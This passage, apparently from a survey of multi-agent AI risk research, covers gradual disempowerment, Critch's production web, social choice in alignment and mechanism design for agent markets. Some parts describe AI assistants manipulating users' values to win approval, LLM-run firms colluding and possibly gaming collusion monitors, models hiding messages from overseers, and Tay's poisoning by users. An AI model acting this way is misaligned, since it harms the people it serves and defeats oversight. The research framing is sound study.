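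Selection may be too slow to matter much. At 25 years per human generation, 12 to 45 generations take 300 to 1,125 years, and developers would redesign their systems many times in that period. The prediction $p/c$ also depends on how long an AI generation is assumed to last, because $p$ and $c$ are both measured per generation.

Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 random combinations of plausible values, with no rewards and no self-restoration. Only 2.4% produced enough alignment for human survival. Making one of four ranges more favourable raised this to between 5.5% and 20.1%, and making all four more favourable raised it to 99.7%. A reward of 20% in ordinary times raised the original 2.4% to 36.4%. Lo and Zhao warn that none of these percentages is a probability of survival. The direction of the effects is more trustworthy than their size: help that goes to everyone provides no incentive, and self-restoration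 weakens the incentive from targeted help.

### Economy, culture and state

Controlling AI also requires people who can manage without it. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao assume that this independence is a disadvantage in normal times and useful only when AI fails. In their model, the share of people who stay independent equals the probability that AI fails within a human generation divided by the size of the disadvantage. If the disadvantage is 30%, a third of people stay independent when the chance of failure is one in ten, but only 3% do when it is one in a hundred. More reliable AI therefore leaves fewer people able to overrule it, even though nobody has decided to give up control.

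Lo and Zhao compare this to gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over institutions as AI replaces the human participation those institutions relied on. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) recounts that Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term in 2025 to contrast this process with a sudden loss of control to AI. The argument concerns three systems that have served people partly because they depended on people to operate.

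| System | Why it responds to people now | What changes if AI replaces them |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Companies need workers, who spend their wages on what companies make | Companies can do more of their business with one another |
| Culture | People create stories, news and customs and choose which to pass on | AI systems create and select more of them |
| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse | Tax comes from AI profits and software carries out orders |

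The theory of comparative advantage gives some reason to expect that people will still find work even if AI is better at every task. AI can't do everything at once, which should leave people the tasks where its advantage is smallest. But a slow and unreliable person can make an automated process worse overall, and the remaining jobs may not pay enough to live on. Investors might also stop funding universities once machines give a better return than educated workers.

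Some experimental evidence suggests that AI systems can change the culture people pass on. Agents changed a group's shared language in Chen and colleagues' 2026 description game and made advertisements more alike in Ju's 2025 experiment. Neither change was very harmful, but apparently nobody chose either of them.

A state loses a safeguard if it no longer needs people who can refuse its orders. In 2025, Köbis and colleagues found that human agents often refused requests to cheat, while language models mostly complied. The cheating involved misreporting die rolls for a few cents, so the experiment shows how the safeguard might disappear but is weak evidence of how often soldiers would refuse to fire on a crowd. *Position*, a version of the argument for the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, points out that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would also have little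 incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented.

The losses reinforce one another because people normally use one system to correct another. Voters can tax a company that harms them, and journalists can expose a corrupt minister. A government that depends on revenue from AI companies will hesitate to restrict them, and those companies can spend part of their profits on lobbying. *Position* adds that AI could give states unprecedented influence over culture and behaviour, making it harder for people to organise resistance. It concludes that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

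Lo and Zhao's result suggests that being needed isn't enough by itself to make institutions treat people well. Workers gained from their employers' need for labour when they could strike or leave for a better employer, which is a form of targeting. People could therefore lose influence long before they become unnecessary if they can no longer tell which institutions serve them, or can't withhold support from those that don't.

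Large companies and bureaucracies have needed at least some people who were healthy and willing enough to run them, which gave people some bargaining power. AI could remove that need. Some critics see nothing new here, since these organisations have long been taking power from ordinary people, but they did so while still depending on people.

### The production web

Critch told an early version of this story in 2021, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions and soon does most of their work. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all companies adopt it. Highly automated companies in materials, construction and utilities then trade mainly with one another and form a "production web" that needs no input from outside. Within a few years they replace nearly all their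 human workers, who receive generous retirement packages.

At first this looks like success, because goods become plentiful and cheap. Regulators can't follow the companies' dealings, and courts that look for harm to consumers find none. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, people depend on them too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

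Critch retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. In the fastest version, self-running organisations that trade in a digital currency reach most major companies within about 150 days.

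Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to continue whichever agents carry out its steps. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. It doesn't matter much who walks in front, and if one person wanders off, the rest keep going and that person catches up. In the production web, competition keeps the process going, so aligning or shutting down one company would only let another take its place. Critch recommends both giving agents strong preferences against harming humanity and making competition less intense.

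The variations show that the story doesn't depend on who automates first. They are weaker evidence that it would happen, because competition prevents effective regulation in every version. If many countries agreed on common rules and enforced them, a country couldn't attract companies by relaxing its own, and the later events in the story wouldn't follow.

### Whether aligned AI would warn people

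If everybody had a loyal and wise AI adviser, it seems unlikely that people would gradually become disempowered without asking about it, or that the advisers would fail to warn them. Critics of the argument therefore expect that solving alignment between one person and one system would prevent many of these problems.

Advice helps when people don't understand what is happening, but it helps less with a social dilemma. For example, two competing companies might still have managers approve every major decision. If one company drops the approvals, it moves faster and takes the other's customers. Both companies' advisers may say that everyone would be better off keeping the managers in charge, but each company still gains by removing them first. The advisers could propose a binding agreement, although somebody would have to enforce it.

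Developers may also limit what an adviser can do. One defender of the argument imagines a helpful and harmless system telling its user that the government needs massive reform, then politely declining to explain how to destabilise it. Refusing is probably a sensible rule for a system with millions of users, but it also protects governments that no longer listen to their citizens.

AI advisers won't all be equally good. In Anthropic's Project Deal in 2026, people barely noticed when a weaker model got them worse prices. If the richest people had the best advisers, nearly everyone else could lose influence even if every adviser were perfectly loyal. Personal AI representatives would still help somewhat, as some defenders of the argument accept.

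Part of the disagreement is about the word "aligned". If it means that a system does roughly what its developer wants, gradual disempowerment can happen even when AI systems are aligned. If it means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought, aligned AI would prevent the problem more or less by definition. Anyone who says that alignment would be enough therefore has to say which meaning they intend.

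*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different objection, that handing decisions to AI may be a good thing. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI might do better in all these respects and increase people's effective control over events. This is a fair criticism of measuring disempowerment by the number of decisions AI makes. A woman who lets an agent manage her savings loses little influence if she can understand the results and dismiss the agent, but she loses a great deal if every alternative would ruin her.

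### Ownership and votes

People could keep their influence without working if they continued to own things. Companies already serve shareholders who don't work for them, and many retired people live comfortably on savings and pensions. If everyone held shares in the whole economy, or the state taxed AI and distributed the money, people could become much richer as AI took over their jobs.

People's share of income matters as well as the size of the economy. Suppose their share falls from 60% to 10% while the economy grows tenfold. Their income rises by two-thirds. But if the price of land also rises tenfold, because AI companies want it for power stations and data centres, people can afford only a sixth as much land. In this example, they could buy more manufactured goods and still struggle to find somewhere to live.

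Keeping a share may also be difficult. An investment fund that tracks today's companies could miss the ones that matter after rapid technological change, and many people own no investments at all. People who do own investments might remain owners in name only, if AI systems make every decision about the assets and nobody else understands them well enough to object.

Property rights and votes both depend on someone enforcing them. Retired people collect their pensions in a society that still needs workers and whose governments still answer to voters. An election result has force because officials, judges and soldiers act on it. If software did all of their jobs, people's rights would depend on who controlled the software. Those rights would not necessarily disappear, since states already protect many people whose work they don't need. People who argue that ownership would be enough protection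 are right that something else has to go wrong first, such as a government no longer enforcing the law against the companies it depends on for revenue.

### Time to respond

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also raises the question of why people couldn't deal with these problems as they emerge. It gives a guess that the danger is a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. That figure is a personal judgement, and the three dangers are hard to separate, since a few people who controlled most AI systems could also stop listening to everyone else.

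A slow process gives people more chances to notice and act than a sudden takeover would. But they would have to act through the same governments, markets and media that were becoming less responsive. The early effects might also be pleasant. In the production web scenario, people receive cheap goods for years before anything they can measure gets worse. The ozone agreement, by contrast, came after scientists had identified specific damage and its cause.

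*Why do we need social singularity?* criticises scenarios by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh, and argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted AI progress. Wars, shortages or major AI failures might interrupt that progress, which would give people time to rebuild skills and institutions before AI could replace them. Similarly, frequent shocks in Lo and Zhao's simulations held back the AI population while people were still increasing their capacity to help.

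## Aligning a system with many people

In the delegation game, each person had their own agent, but a city's traffic system or a popular chatbot serves many people at once. If two of them want different things, the system can't match both sets of preferences exactly, so it can only be aligned with some combination of them. Getting AI to do what humanity as a whole would want also requires a way to combine the preferences of people who disagree. Social choice theory studies how to do this.

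### A vote without a winner

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla share an assistant that will book one restaurant for all three.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Italian | Thai | Indian |
| Ben | Thai | Indian | Italian |
| Carla | Indian | Italian | Thai |

Ana and Carla prefer Italian to Thai, Ana and Ben prefer Thai to Indian, and Ben and Carla prefer Indian to Italian. Each person's ranking is consistent, but whatever the assistant books, two of the three would have preferred the same alternative. Voting in rounds doesn't solve this, because whoever sets the order can get any result. If the first vote is between Italian and Thai, Italian wins and then loses to Indian. If the first vote is between Thai and Indian, Thai wins and then loses to Italian.

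### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem isn't limited to majority voting. He considered all rules that turn the rankings of two or more people into one group ranking of at least three options, and set four conditions that such a rule should meet.

- The rule works whatever rankings people have.
- The group ranking covers all the options and contains no cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
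- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two. This condition is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The only rules that meet all four are dictatorships, in which the group always prefers whatever one particular person prefers.

The theorem doesn't apply to a choice between two options, where majority voting works well. Majority voting also can't produce cycles if three people are choosing, say, how much to spend, and each prefers amounts closer to their own ideal. The theorem covers only rules that use rankings, so it doesn't apply to a rule that compares how strongly different people feel.

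The usual way out is to drop the independence condition, which allows many sensible rules. These rules can disagree completely. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters, of whom 4 rank the options ABC, 4 ACB, 9 BCA, 4 CAB and 2 CBA.

| Rule | How it works here | Winner |
|---|---|---|
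| Borda count | Two points for each first place and one for each second: C gets 25, B 24, A 20 | C |
| Instant runoff | C has the fewest first places and drops out, then A beats B by 12 to 11 | A |
| Ranked pairs | The majorities form a cycle, so the narrowest one (A over B) is ignored | B |

Collective alignment targets are therefore still possible under Arrow's theorem, but somebody has to pick the rule for combining people's preferences, and that choice can decide the outcome.

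### Learning from several people at once

Arrow took people's true rankings as given, but an AI system has to find them out. An assistance game models how it might do this for one person. The person and the assistant receive the same payoff, but at first only the person knows what it depends on, so the assistant learns by watching what the person does. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces the idea to papers by Fern and colleagues in 2014 and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016. Early versions were small, with around ten reward parameters or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* uses an environment with about $10^{400}$ possible goals.

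In a multi-principal assistance game, defined by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, one assistant acts for several people. It tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs, while each person cares about their own. A person can therefore gain by misleading the assistant, which is not the case when it acts for only one person.

The obvious way to sway a system that learns from many people is to exaggerate. Suppose three people rate an answer from 0 to 10 and the system uses the average. Ana thinks the answer deserves a 3, and the others give it a 6. If she is honest, the average is 5, but if she reports 0, it falls to 4, closer to the 3 she wants. Pranksters used a cruder version of this tactic in 2016 on Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter users. They sent it extreme racist messages, and in less than 24 hours it was including racist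 comments in its own messages.

A theorem by Allan Gibbard implies that whenever three or more outcomes are possible and no single person dictates the result, somebody will sometimes have a reason to act strategically. Random procedures help little, since the only ones that remove this incentive draw lots between rules that either let one person choose or allow just two outcomes. Fickinger and colleagues also found a fast way to work out a good lie against a common family of algorithms that learn from demonstrations, so the difficulty of lying well won't always prevent it.

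Conitzer and colleagues point out that Ana can't gain by exaggerating if the system uses the median rating, which is 6 whether she reports 3 or 0. This works when people want a single number to be as close as possible to their own ideal, but few real decisions are like that.

To remedy this, Fickinger and colleagues propose learning from actions that have consequences for the people who take them. Suppose Ana values three restaurants at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The assistant books the one with the most votes and draws lots to break ties. Ben votes for Ana's second choice and Carla votes for Ana's third. If Ana votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth 0.33 to her on average, but if she votes for her second choice, it wins and she gets 0.4. Now suppose each person votes by eating at a restaurant. An honest vote is then worth 0.5 for that meal plus 0.33 for the booking, or 0.83, while a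 vote for her second choice is worth only 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. With three voters and three options, the share of possible preferences that give a voter some reason to vote strategically falls from a third to a ninth.

In general, person $i$ chooses a demonstration $\tau_i$ to maximise

$$\beta R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}\,R_i\big(g(\tau_i, \tau_{-i})\big)$$

where $R_i$ is the person's payoff, $g$ is what the assistant does after seeing everyone's demonstrations, and $\beta$ is how much the demonstration itself matters compared with the assistant's later behaviour. Suppose each demonstration is a single choice and payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to $M$. A lie costs at least $\beta$ and gains at most $M$, so everyone is honest if $\beta$ is greater than $M$.

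This condition is hard to meet. In a small simulated world, a strategic person became honest only when $\beta$ was above about 100. A system that watches people for a week and then acts for years would have a very low $\beta$, so the remedy is weakest when people have the most to gain by lying.

Honest demonstrations can also be uninformative. If Ana values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0 and Ben values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the second option has the highest total, but each of them would demonstrate only their favourite. Fickinger and colleagues suggest rewarding people only the first time they choose each action, so that they move on to their second and third choices. The researchers tested their methods only on simple problems.

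### The voting rule inside ordinary training

Developers of language models already combine the preferences of many people, usually without calling it voting. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers. The developer fits a reward model to these comparisons, which gives every answer a single score, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. Using a single score treats disagreement between people as noise around one correct opinion.

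According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the standard method amounts to a Borda count. With unlimited comparisons and a separate score for each answer, the reward model ranks answers in exactly the order of

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

which is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers answer $y$ to a randomly chosen alternative $y'$. The rule favours answers that most people find acceptable over ones that some love and others hate. That can be a sensible compromise, although critics of the Borda count complain that it rewards blandness.

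The Borda count, which gives an answer one point each time a person ranks it above another answer, is sensitive to near-copies. Suppose three people prefer answer A to answer B and two prefer B, so A wins by 3 points to 2. The model then generates a slightly worse paraphrase of B, which everyone ranks just below the original. A now gets 6 points, B gets 7 and the paraphrase gets 2, so B wins although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Language models often produce such paraphrases. One fix is to give less weight to answers that are similar to many others, but developers then have to decide what counts as similar.

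Practical reward models have a further problem because they use the same parameters to score every answer. Ge and colleagues proved in 2024 that a simple reward model can score one answer below another even when everybody prefers the first. This happens when ranking that pair wrongly lets the model fit the other comparisons better.

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to choose the rule for combining preferences deliberately. Instead of asking one person to rank each set of answers, a developer could ask a jury and combine its rankings with a stated voting rule before training the reward model. Alternatively, the developer could predict how a representative sample of the population would rate each answer and combine the predictions. The case for this is strong because training combines people's preferences anyway, and outsiders can examine and criticise a rule only if they know what it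 is. The hard part is agreeing on the rule and on who gets a vote, since a company free to choose among the three rules in the table could use that choice to decide the winner.

A rule can also choose at random. A maximal lottery sets the probabilities so that no alternative would beat it on average in majority comparisons. For Ana, Ben and Carla, it gives each restaurant a one-in-three chance. Halpern and colleagues compare maximal lotteries with standard reward learning by distortion, the best possible average welfare divided by the welfare actually achieved. Let $\eta$ measure how reliably people pick the answer they value more. When $\eta$ is large, the worst-case distortion is at least about $\eta$ for standard reward learning and at most about $\eta/2$ for the lottery. No rule that gets one comparison from each person can guarantee better. With the lottery, however, two people who ask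 the same question may get different answers, which is harmless for restaurants but awkward for medical advice.

### Bargaining

Votes don't measure how much people care. Suppose one plan gives Ana and Ben a payoff of 2 each, and another gives Ana 3 and Ben 1. The average payoff is the same under both plans. John Nash's bargaining solution instead multiplies each person's gain over having no deal. If both would otherwise get nothing, the products are 4 and 3, so it selects the even plan. Multiplying all of Ana's payoffs by ten would multiply both products by ten and leave the choice unchanged. Bargaining therefore doesn't require comparing one person's stakes with another's, a comparison that perfectly aligned agents in the delegation game could not make.

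But the result depends on what happens if the talks fail. If Ana could get 1.5 without a deal and Ben would still get nothing, the even plan scores 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the uneven plan scores 1.5 × 1 = 1.5, so the uneven plan wins. Bargaining favours whoever needs the agreement least, so it would do little for people who had already lost their influence through gradual disempowerment, since they would do badly without a deal.

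It also needs information that ordinary feedback doesn't contain. If people split evenly between two answers, they may disagree strongly or hardly care. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person can't distinguish these cases, but two per person can be enough under fairly mild assumptions.

### Different systems for different groups

Developers could build pluralistic systems, which serve people with different values differently. They might train a separate reward model for each group, adjust one model to each user, or show everyone several typical answers side by side. A minority then doesn't have to accept the majority's choice, and for many questions, such as the style of a poem, there is no reason why it should.

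This only works for decisions that people can take separately. A national government can't easily run two tax systems for citizens who disagree about tax. Conitzer and colleagues also warn that separate AI systems may come into conflict, and Halpern and colleagues warn that personalised ones may reinforce what their users already believe. Ana's and Ben's assistants also came to hold several tables each because each assistant served its own user perfectly. Pluralism settles whose wishes each system follows, but it doesn't resolve the social dilemmas between the systems.

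### Aligning institutions as well

A good voting rule won't help much if the organisation that runs the system has other goals. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who wants meaningful connection with others. A recommendation system treats this wish as engagement, the company counts daily active users, and investors see quarterly revenue. Full-stack alignment means simultaneously aligning AI systems and the institutions around them with what people value.

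Edelman and colleagues think rankings contain too little information to align a system with many people. A ranking can't distinguish a lasting value from an addiction or a response to social pressure, and it leaves out people's reasons. They propose "thick models of value", structured descriptions that include those reasons. One application would be an intermediary that negotiates with an AI company on behalf of thousands of users and pays the company according to how much their lives improve. The company would then lose money by making its assistant addictive.

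This proposal deals more directly than the others here with systems that obey their operators while the public loses out. It is also the furthest from practice, and its supporters describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical". Somebody would have to measure whether a person's life had improved, and a company paid by that measure would have a strong incentive to game it. Somebody would also have to decide which wishes count as values. Edelman and colleagues want to restrict the form that values take without dictating their content, but a person whose wish is excluded may feel that its content has been judged anyway.

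### A trial with Americans

Members of the public have tried one part of the programme, a method called Moral Graph Elicitation. Klingefjord and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Full-Stack Alignment*, developed it. A language model interviews people about how ChatGPT should handle difficult cases, such as a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply. Some participants began with an answer like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible" and ended up with considerations such as whether the girl could talk to mentors with more life experience.

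Participants then judge whether a person becomes wiser by moving from one such value to another in a given situation. These judgements form a network, and an algorithm uses it to find the values that rank as wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its output were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

That is an encouraging result on a divisive subject. A good collective decision depends largely on the losing side accepting the outcome, which no theorem can guarantee. But the figure measures what people thought of the procedure. Turning the winning values into a chatbot's behaviour is a separate step, so the trial doesn't show that anyone would like the resulting answers. The interviewer may also have influenced the participants. Edelman and colleagues themselves warn that after a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to distinguish what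 people wanted from what they accepted at the system's suggestion.

### A person who is not of one mind

All these methods assume that each person has settled preferences. Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023), of the Prague group, dispute this in *The self-unalignment problem*. In their model, a person consists of several parts with different wants, a shared picture of the world, and a rule that turns the parts' wants into action. The restaurant cycle could then occur within one person, if one part of Ana cares about price, another about taste and a third about health.

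"What Ana wants" might mean what her rule produces, what the separate parts want, or what a better rule would produce. An assistant can go wrong with each. If it follows the rule's output, it will neglect the parts that usually lose. If it acts on what the parts want instead of what she decides, it may overrule her. Kulveit and Hadshar imagine a user asking for help choosing a holiday for two. The assistant calculates that, after years of reflection, the user would want to leave their partner, so it books somewhere horrible to cause the break-up.

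There is a third possibility, in which the assistant changes the person. Suppose Ana can spend her evenings on work or with friends, and that her ambitious side determines how she rates her assistant 60% of the time. An assistant that always schedules work gets her approval on 60% of evenings. If it gradually persuades her to care less about her friends, until her ambitious side determines 90% of the ratings, it gets her approval on 90% of evenings for the same schedule. When a share $w$ of the ratings comes from one side and the rest from the other, the best fixed schedule earns approval

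$$\max(w,\,1-w)$$

which is lowest when the two sides are evenly matched. Any push away from balance pays, in either direction. A developer who trained an assistant on user approval could create this incentive without intending to.

This harms Ana because she loses something she valued, and her ratings can't reveal the loss because after the change she is satisfied. The assistant also has no reason to favour the side she would choose after careful thought. It gains most easily by strengthening whichever side is already ahead or is easier to influence. Glickman and Sharot's experiments show that a biased algorithm can shift people's own judgements, but that algorithm wasn't trying to change anyone, so the experiments don't show that assistants will try to.

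One commenter on the post observed that becoming more consistent is often good for people. Someone who wants to stop smoking would welcome an assistant that weakened the craving. The value of such a change seems to depend on whether the person chose its direction and could still reverse it.

Kulveit and Hadshar don't offer a solution. Asking people which of their wants they want to have only moves the conflict to their preferences about those wants. Letting the parts of a person bargain also has a drawback. Critch proved that if the parties have different beliefs, an efficient joint policy gradually gives priority to whoever predicts events best. A part of Ana that was bad at forecasting would lose influence, however strong its preferences were. Kulveit and Hadshar think Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer,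 addresses the right problem, but nobody has turned it into something a developer could train a model on.

Another commenter suggested giving up on inferring values and instead building AI that does what it is told and causes no damage, because death and destruction are easier to define than a good life. Someone replied that people already disagree about whether some kinds of surgery are harm or improvement. Even a rule against damage would therefore need a way to combine people's views.

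## Rules and institutions for mixed societies

A developer can retrain its own agent and a user can give an assistant new instructions, but nobody controls every agent in a city or a market. People can still change the situation the agents act in. A large enough cancellation fee, for example, would stop Ana's and Ben's assistants from holding several tables. Economists call this mechanism design, which means choosing the rules of a game so that players who pursue their own goals produce the result the designer wants.

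### A rule that makes honesty pay

Suppose a hotel has one room left, which is worth $100 to Ana, $80 to Ben and $50 to Carla. Their assistants bid for it. The hotel wants the room to go to whoever values it most, but it doesn't know these values, and bidders who pay what they bid have a reason to bid less than the room is worth to them. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If all three bid honestly, Ana gets the room for $80 and gains $20.

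If the room is worth $v$ to a bidder and the highest rival bid is $b$, the bidder gains $v - b$ by winning and nothing by losing, so the bid affects only whether the bidder wins. An honest bid of $v$ wins when $v$ is greater than $b$, which is exactly when winning is worthwhile. If Ana bid $90, nothing would change. If she bid $70, she would lose the room and her gain of $20. If Ben bid $110, he would win and pay $100 for a room worth $80 to him. An honest bid is therefore at least as good as any other, whatever the rivals do.

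This argument assumes that rival bids are fixed, which is a mistake if the bidders can communicate privately. Ana's assistant could ask Ben's to bid nothing, win the room for $50 and give Ben's half of the $30 it saves. Ben's assistant would have no reason to break the deal, because it would have to bid more than $100 to win. If winners paid their own bids, Ana's assistant would bid just over $50, and Ben's could break the deal and win by bidding $60. The second-price rule therefore gives a lone bidder a reason to bid honestly but also makes collusion more stable.

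Copies of one model may be able to collude without communicating. If all three assistants decide to bid half of what the room is worth to their users, Ana pays $40. No assistant would gain by bidding low alone, but copies that reason alike may not treat their choices as separate. Copies can also share a mistake. If a misleading advertisement convinces all three that the room is worth $40 more than it is, Ana pays $120 for a room worth $100 to her. If it had fooled only her assistant, she would have paid $80.

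The hotel can cheat too, by entering a false bidder at $99. Preventing that requires knowing who is behind each bid.

### Identity and reputation

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each agent a lasting identifier tied to cryptographic keys, so that it can sign its transactions. The agent could then collect credentials, which are signed statements such as "this seller delivered the goods". A marketplace would issue the credential, the seller's agent would store it, and a buyer's agent would check the signature. Agents could also use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. For example, an agent could prove that it can afford a purchase without disclosing its budget.

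Some schemes also need proof that each account belongs to a different real person. Otherwise, one user could create a thousand accounts and claim a thousand shares of a common resource. Possible proofs include iris scans and networks in which verified people vouch for one another.

The best evidence that reputation works comes from studies of people. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) summarises laboratory games in which people cooperated more when they could see who was trustworthy or vote to exclude free riders. A person who cheats can't easily take on a new identity, but an operator can discard an agent's identity and create another. An operator could also keep the identity and replace the model behind it, so that the new model inherits a good record it didn't earn. A buyer who checks an agent's credential still has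 to trust whoever issued it.

### Sanctions, tested in a simulated market

Reputation matters little to an operator who doesn't need repeat business, so a market may also need penalties. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested whether penalties would stop AI-run firms from dividing up a market. The test used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms could each make the same two products, one for $40 a unit and the other for $50, but the product that was cheaper to make was different for each firm. No people took part as managers or customers.

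In the 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues on which this test was based, a product's price was $100 - Q/2$, where $Q$ was the total produced. At the Nash equilibrium of a single round, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both products sell for about $63, and each firm earns about $1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, the price rises to $70 and each earns $1,800. A penalty deters this if

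$$pS \geq \Delta\pi$$

where $\Delta\pi$ is the gain from colluding ($356 a round here), $p$ is the probability that collusion leads to a penalty, and $S$ is the expected penalty. A fine of 35% of the $1,800 profit would have to follow at least 56% of the time, but a fine of 100% only 20% of the time.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes. In the first, the firms had no rules beyond those of the market. In the second, their prompts banned collusion and market division. The third used a governance graph, a published list of the states a firm can be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm could go from active to warned, then fined, then suspended. Warnings and suspensions expired after a set time, and a fined firm could improve its status by changing its behaviour. An ordinary program checked the firms' output for suspicious patterns, and another applied the listed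 penalties and logged every step. Fines rose from 35% to 75% and then 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Each round, every firm received a notice of its status and advice on how to improve it.

The researchers ran each regime 90 times, using same-model and mixed pairs of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how much each firm specialised and how much one firm dominated each product.

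| | No added rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs scored as severe | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Firms' combined profit per run | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The graph reduced the score for all six combinations of models. The written ban made no reliable difference, and GPT-5 Mini's score was higher with the ban than without it. Without added rules, pairs of different models scored about as high as pairs of the same model, so mixing models was no substitute for enforcement. Under the graph, the system issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and acted at least once in 81 of the 90 runs.

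The results are good evidence that agents respond more to penalties than to a ban in a prompt, but weaker evidence that customers would benefit. The program that triggered the fines used the same measures of specialisation and dominance as the collusion score, and the firms also received notices advising them to diversify. They may have learned to lower their scores without colluding less. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the advice.

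A high score also doesn't necessarily mean high prices. Lin and colleagues' firms often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other, which gives a price of $57.50, below the competitive price. Profits in the newer study may not have been high either. Two competing firms would together earn about $2,889 a round, so they would take about 28 rounds to earn $79,829, the average for the firms with no added rules. The agents saw a rolling history of 30 rounds. If the runs lasted at least that long, the firms with no added rules earned no more on average than competitors would have, even though their collusion was scored as "severe".

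### Liability

A fine works only if somebody has to pay it. Tomašev and colleagues list seven possible causes of harm by an agent, including a faulty model, a malicious user, an attack by another agent and misalignment that develops only as agents interact. Different parties might be liable in each case. When several agents cause harm together, Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating the group as one accountable entity, much as the law treats a company. This avoids a search for one guilty agent, which could fail in cases like the misleading advertisement, where every agent did its own job honestly. But unlike a company, a group of agents may have no assets or address, and it may break up before anybody sues. The law would probably have to require insurance or a deposit, or make the operators pay.

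Enforcement also has to be fast enough. Tomašev and colleagues propose automated overseers that monitor the market, automated adjudicators that can briefly freeze an account, and human experts for the most difficult or serious cases. The system would depend on tamper-proof records and on overseers not colluding with the agents they monitor. Models can also sometimes hide messages from an overseer.

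### Mediators and binding commitments

Agents can also bind themselves, without penalties from outside. Suppose a booking service offers to act for Ana and Ben. If both sign up, it books one table for each. If only one signs up, it holds several for that person. If Ben has signed up, Ana gets 3 by signing up too and at most 2 by staying out. If he hasn't, signing up gives her the same result as holding several tables herself, which is already her best choice. Neither can lose by signing up, and if both do, they escape the social dilemma.

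The two assistants could also use a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically, instead of a mediator. Each would put down a deposit and get it back only if it booked a single table. Any deposit worth more than 1 would be enough to deter an assistant from holding several tables, because doing so always gains its user 1. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* describes a programme at ARIA, a British government research agency, based on the idea that agents could make such contracts securely, in large numbers and without intermediaries. Koster and colleagues cite experiments in which contracts that enforced a minimum contribution made people more cooperative.

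A contract can be enforced only if breaches can be detected. Ana's assistant could book one table in her name and three more under false names, so commitments depend on reliable identities. Contracts also protect only the parties who sign them. In the hotel auction, the ring could have failed because Ana's assistant might refuse to pay Ben his $15 afterwards. A smart contract would remove that risk, and the hotel would lose $30. Anyone who provides tools for binding agreements therefore also needs rules about which agreements are allowed.

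### Separating agent markets from the human economy

Mediators and penalties may not prevent every crash, so another approach is to limit how far the damage spreads. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. They classify these economies by whether someone designed them or they emerged on their own, and by permeability, which is how much events inside and outside the economy can affect each other.

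| | Permeable | Impermeable |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent | Agents simply join the existing economy | Agents trade mostly among themselves because dealing with people is difficult |
| Intentional | A planned market with registered agents and controlled links to ordinary money | A sealed market for experiments |

Tomašev and colleagues expect an economy of AI agents to emerge without deliberate design and to be closely connected to the human economy, unless people act to prevent it. A completely sealed agent economy would be useless, so people have to decide how many connections to allow and where. For instance, regulators might require agents in high-risk sectors to pass tests in a sealed market before they enter the human economy.

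One way to limit the connection is to give agents their own currency. Suppose a shop's agents hold $1 million worth of it but can exchange only $20,000 a day. A panic among the agents could then drain at most $20,000 a day from the shop's ordinary accounts, giving the owner time to react. The shop would still lose the value of its agents' holdings.

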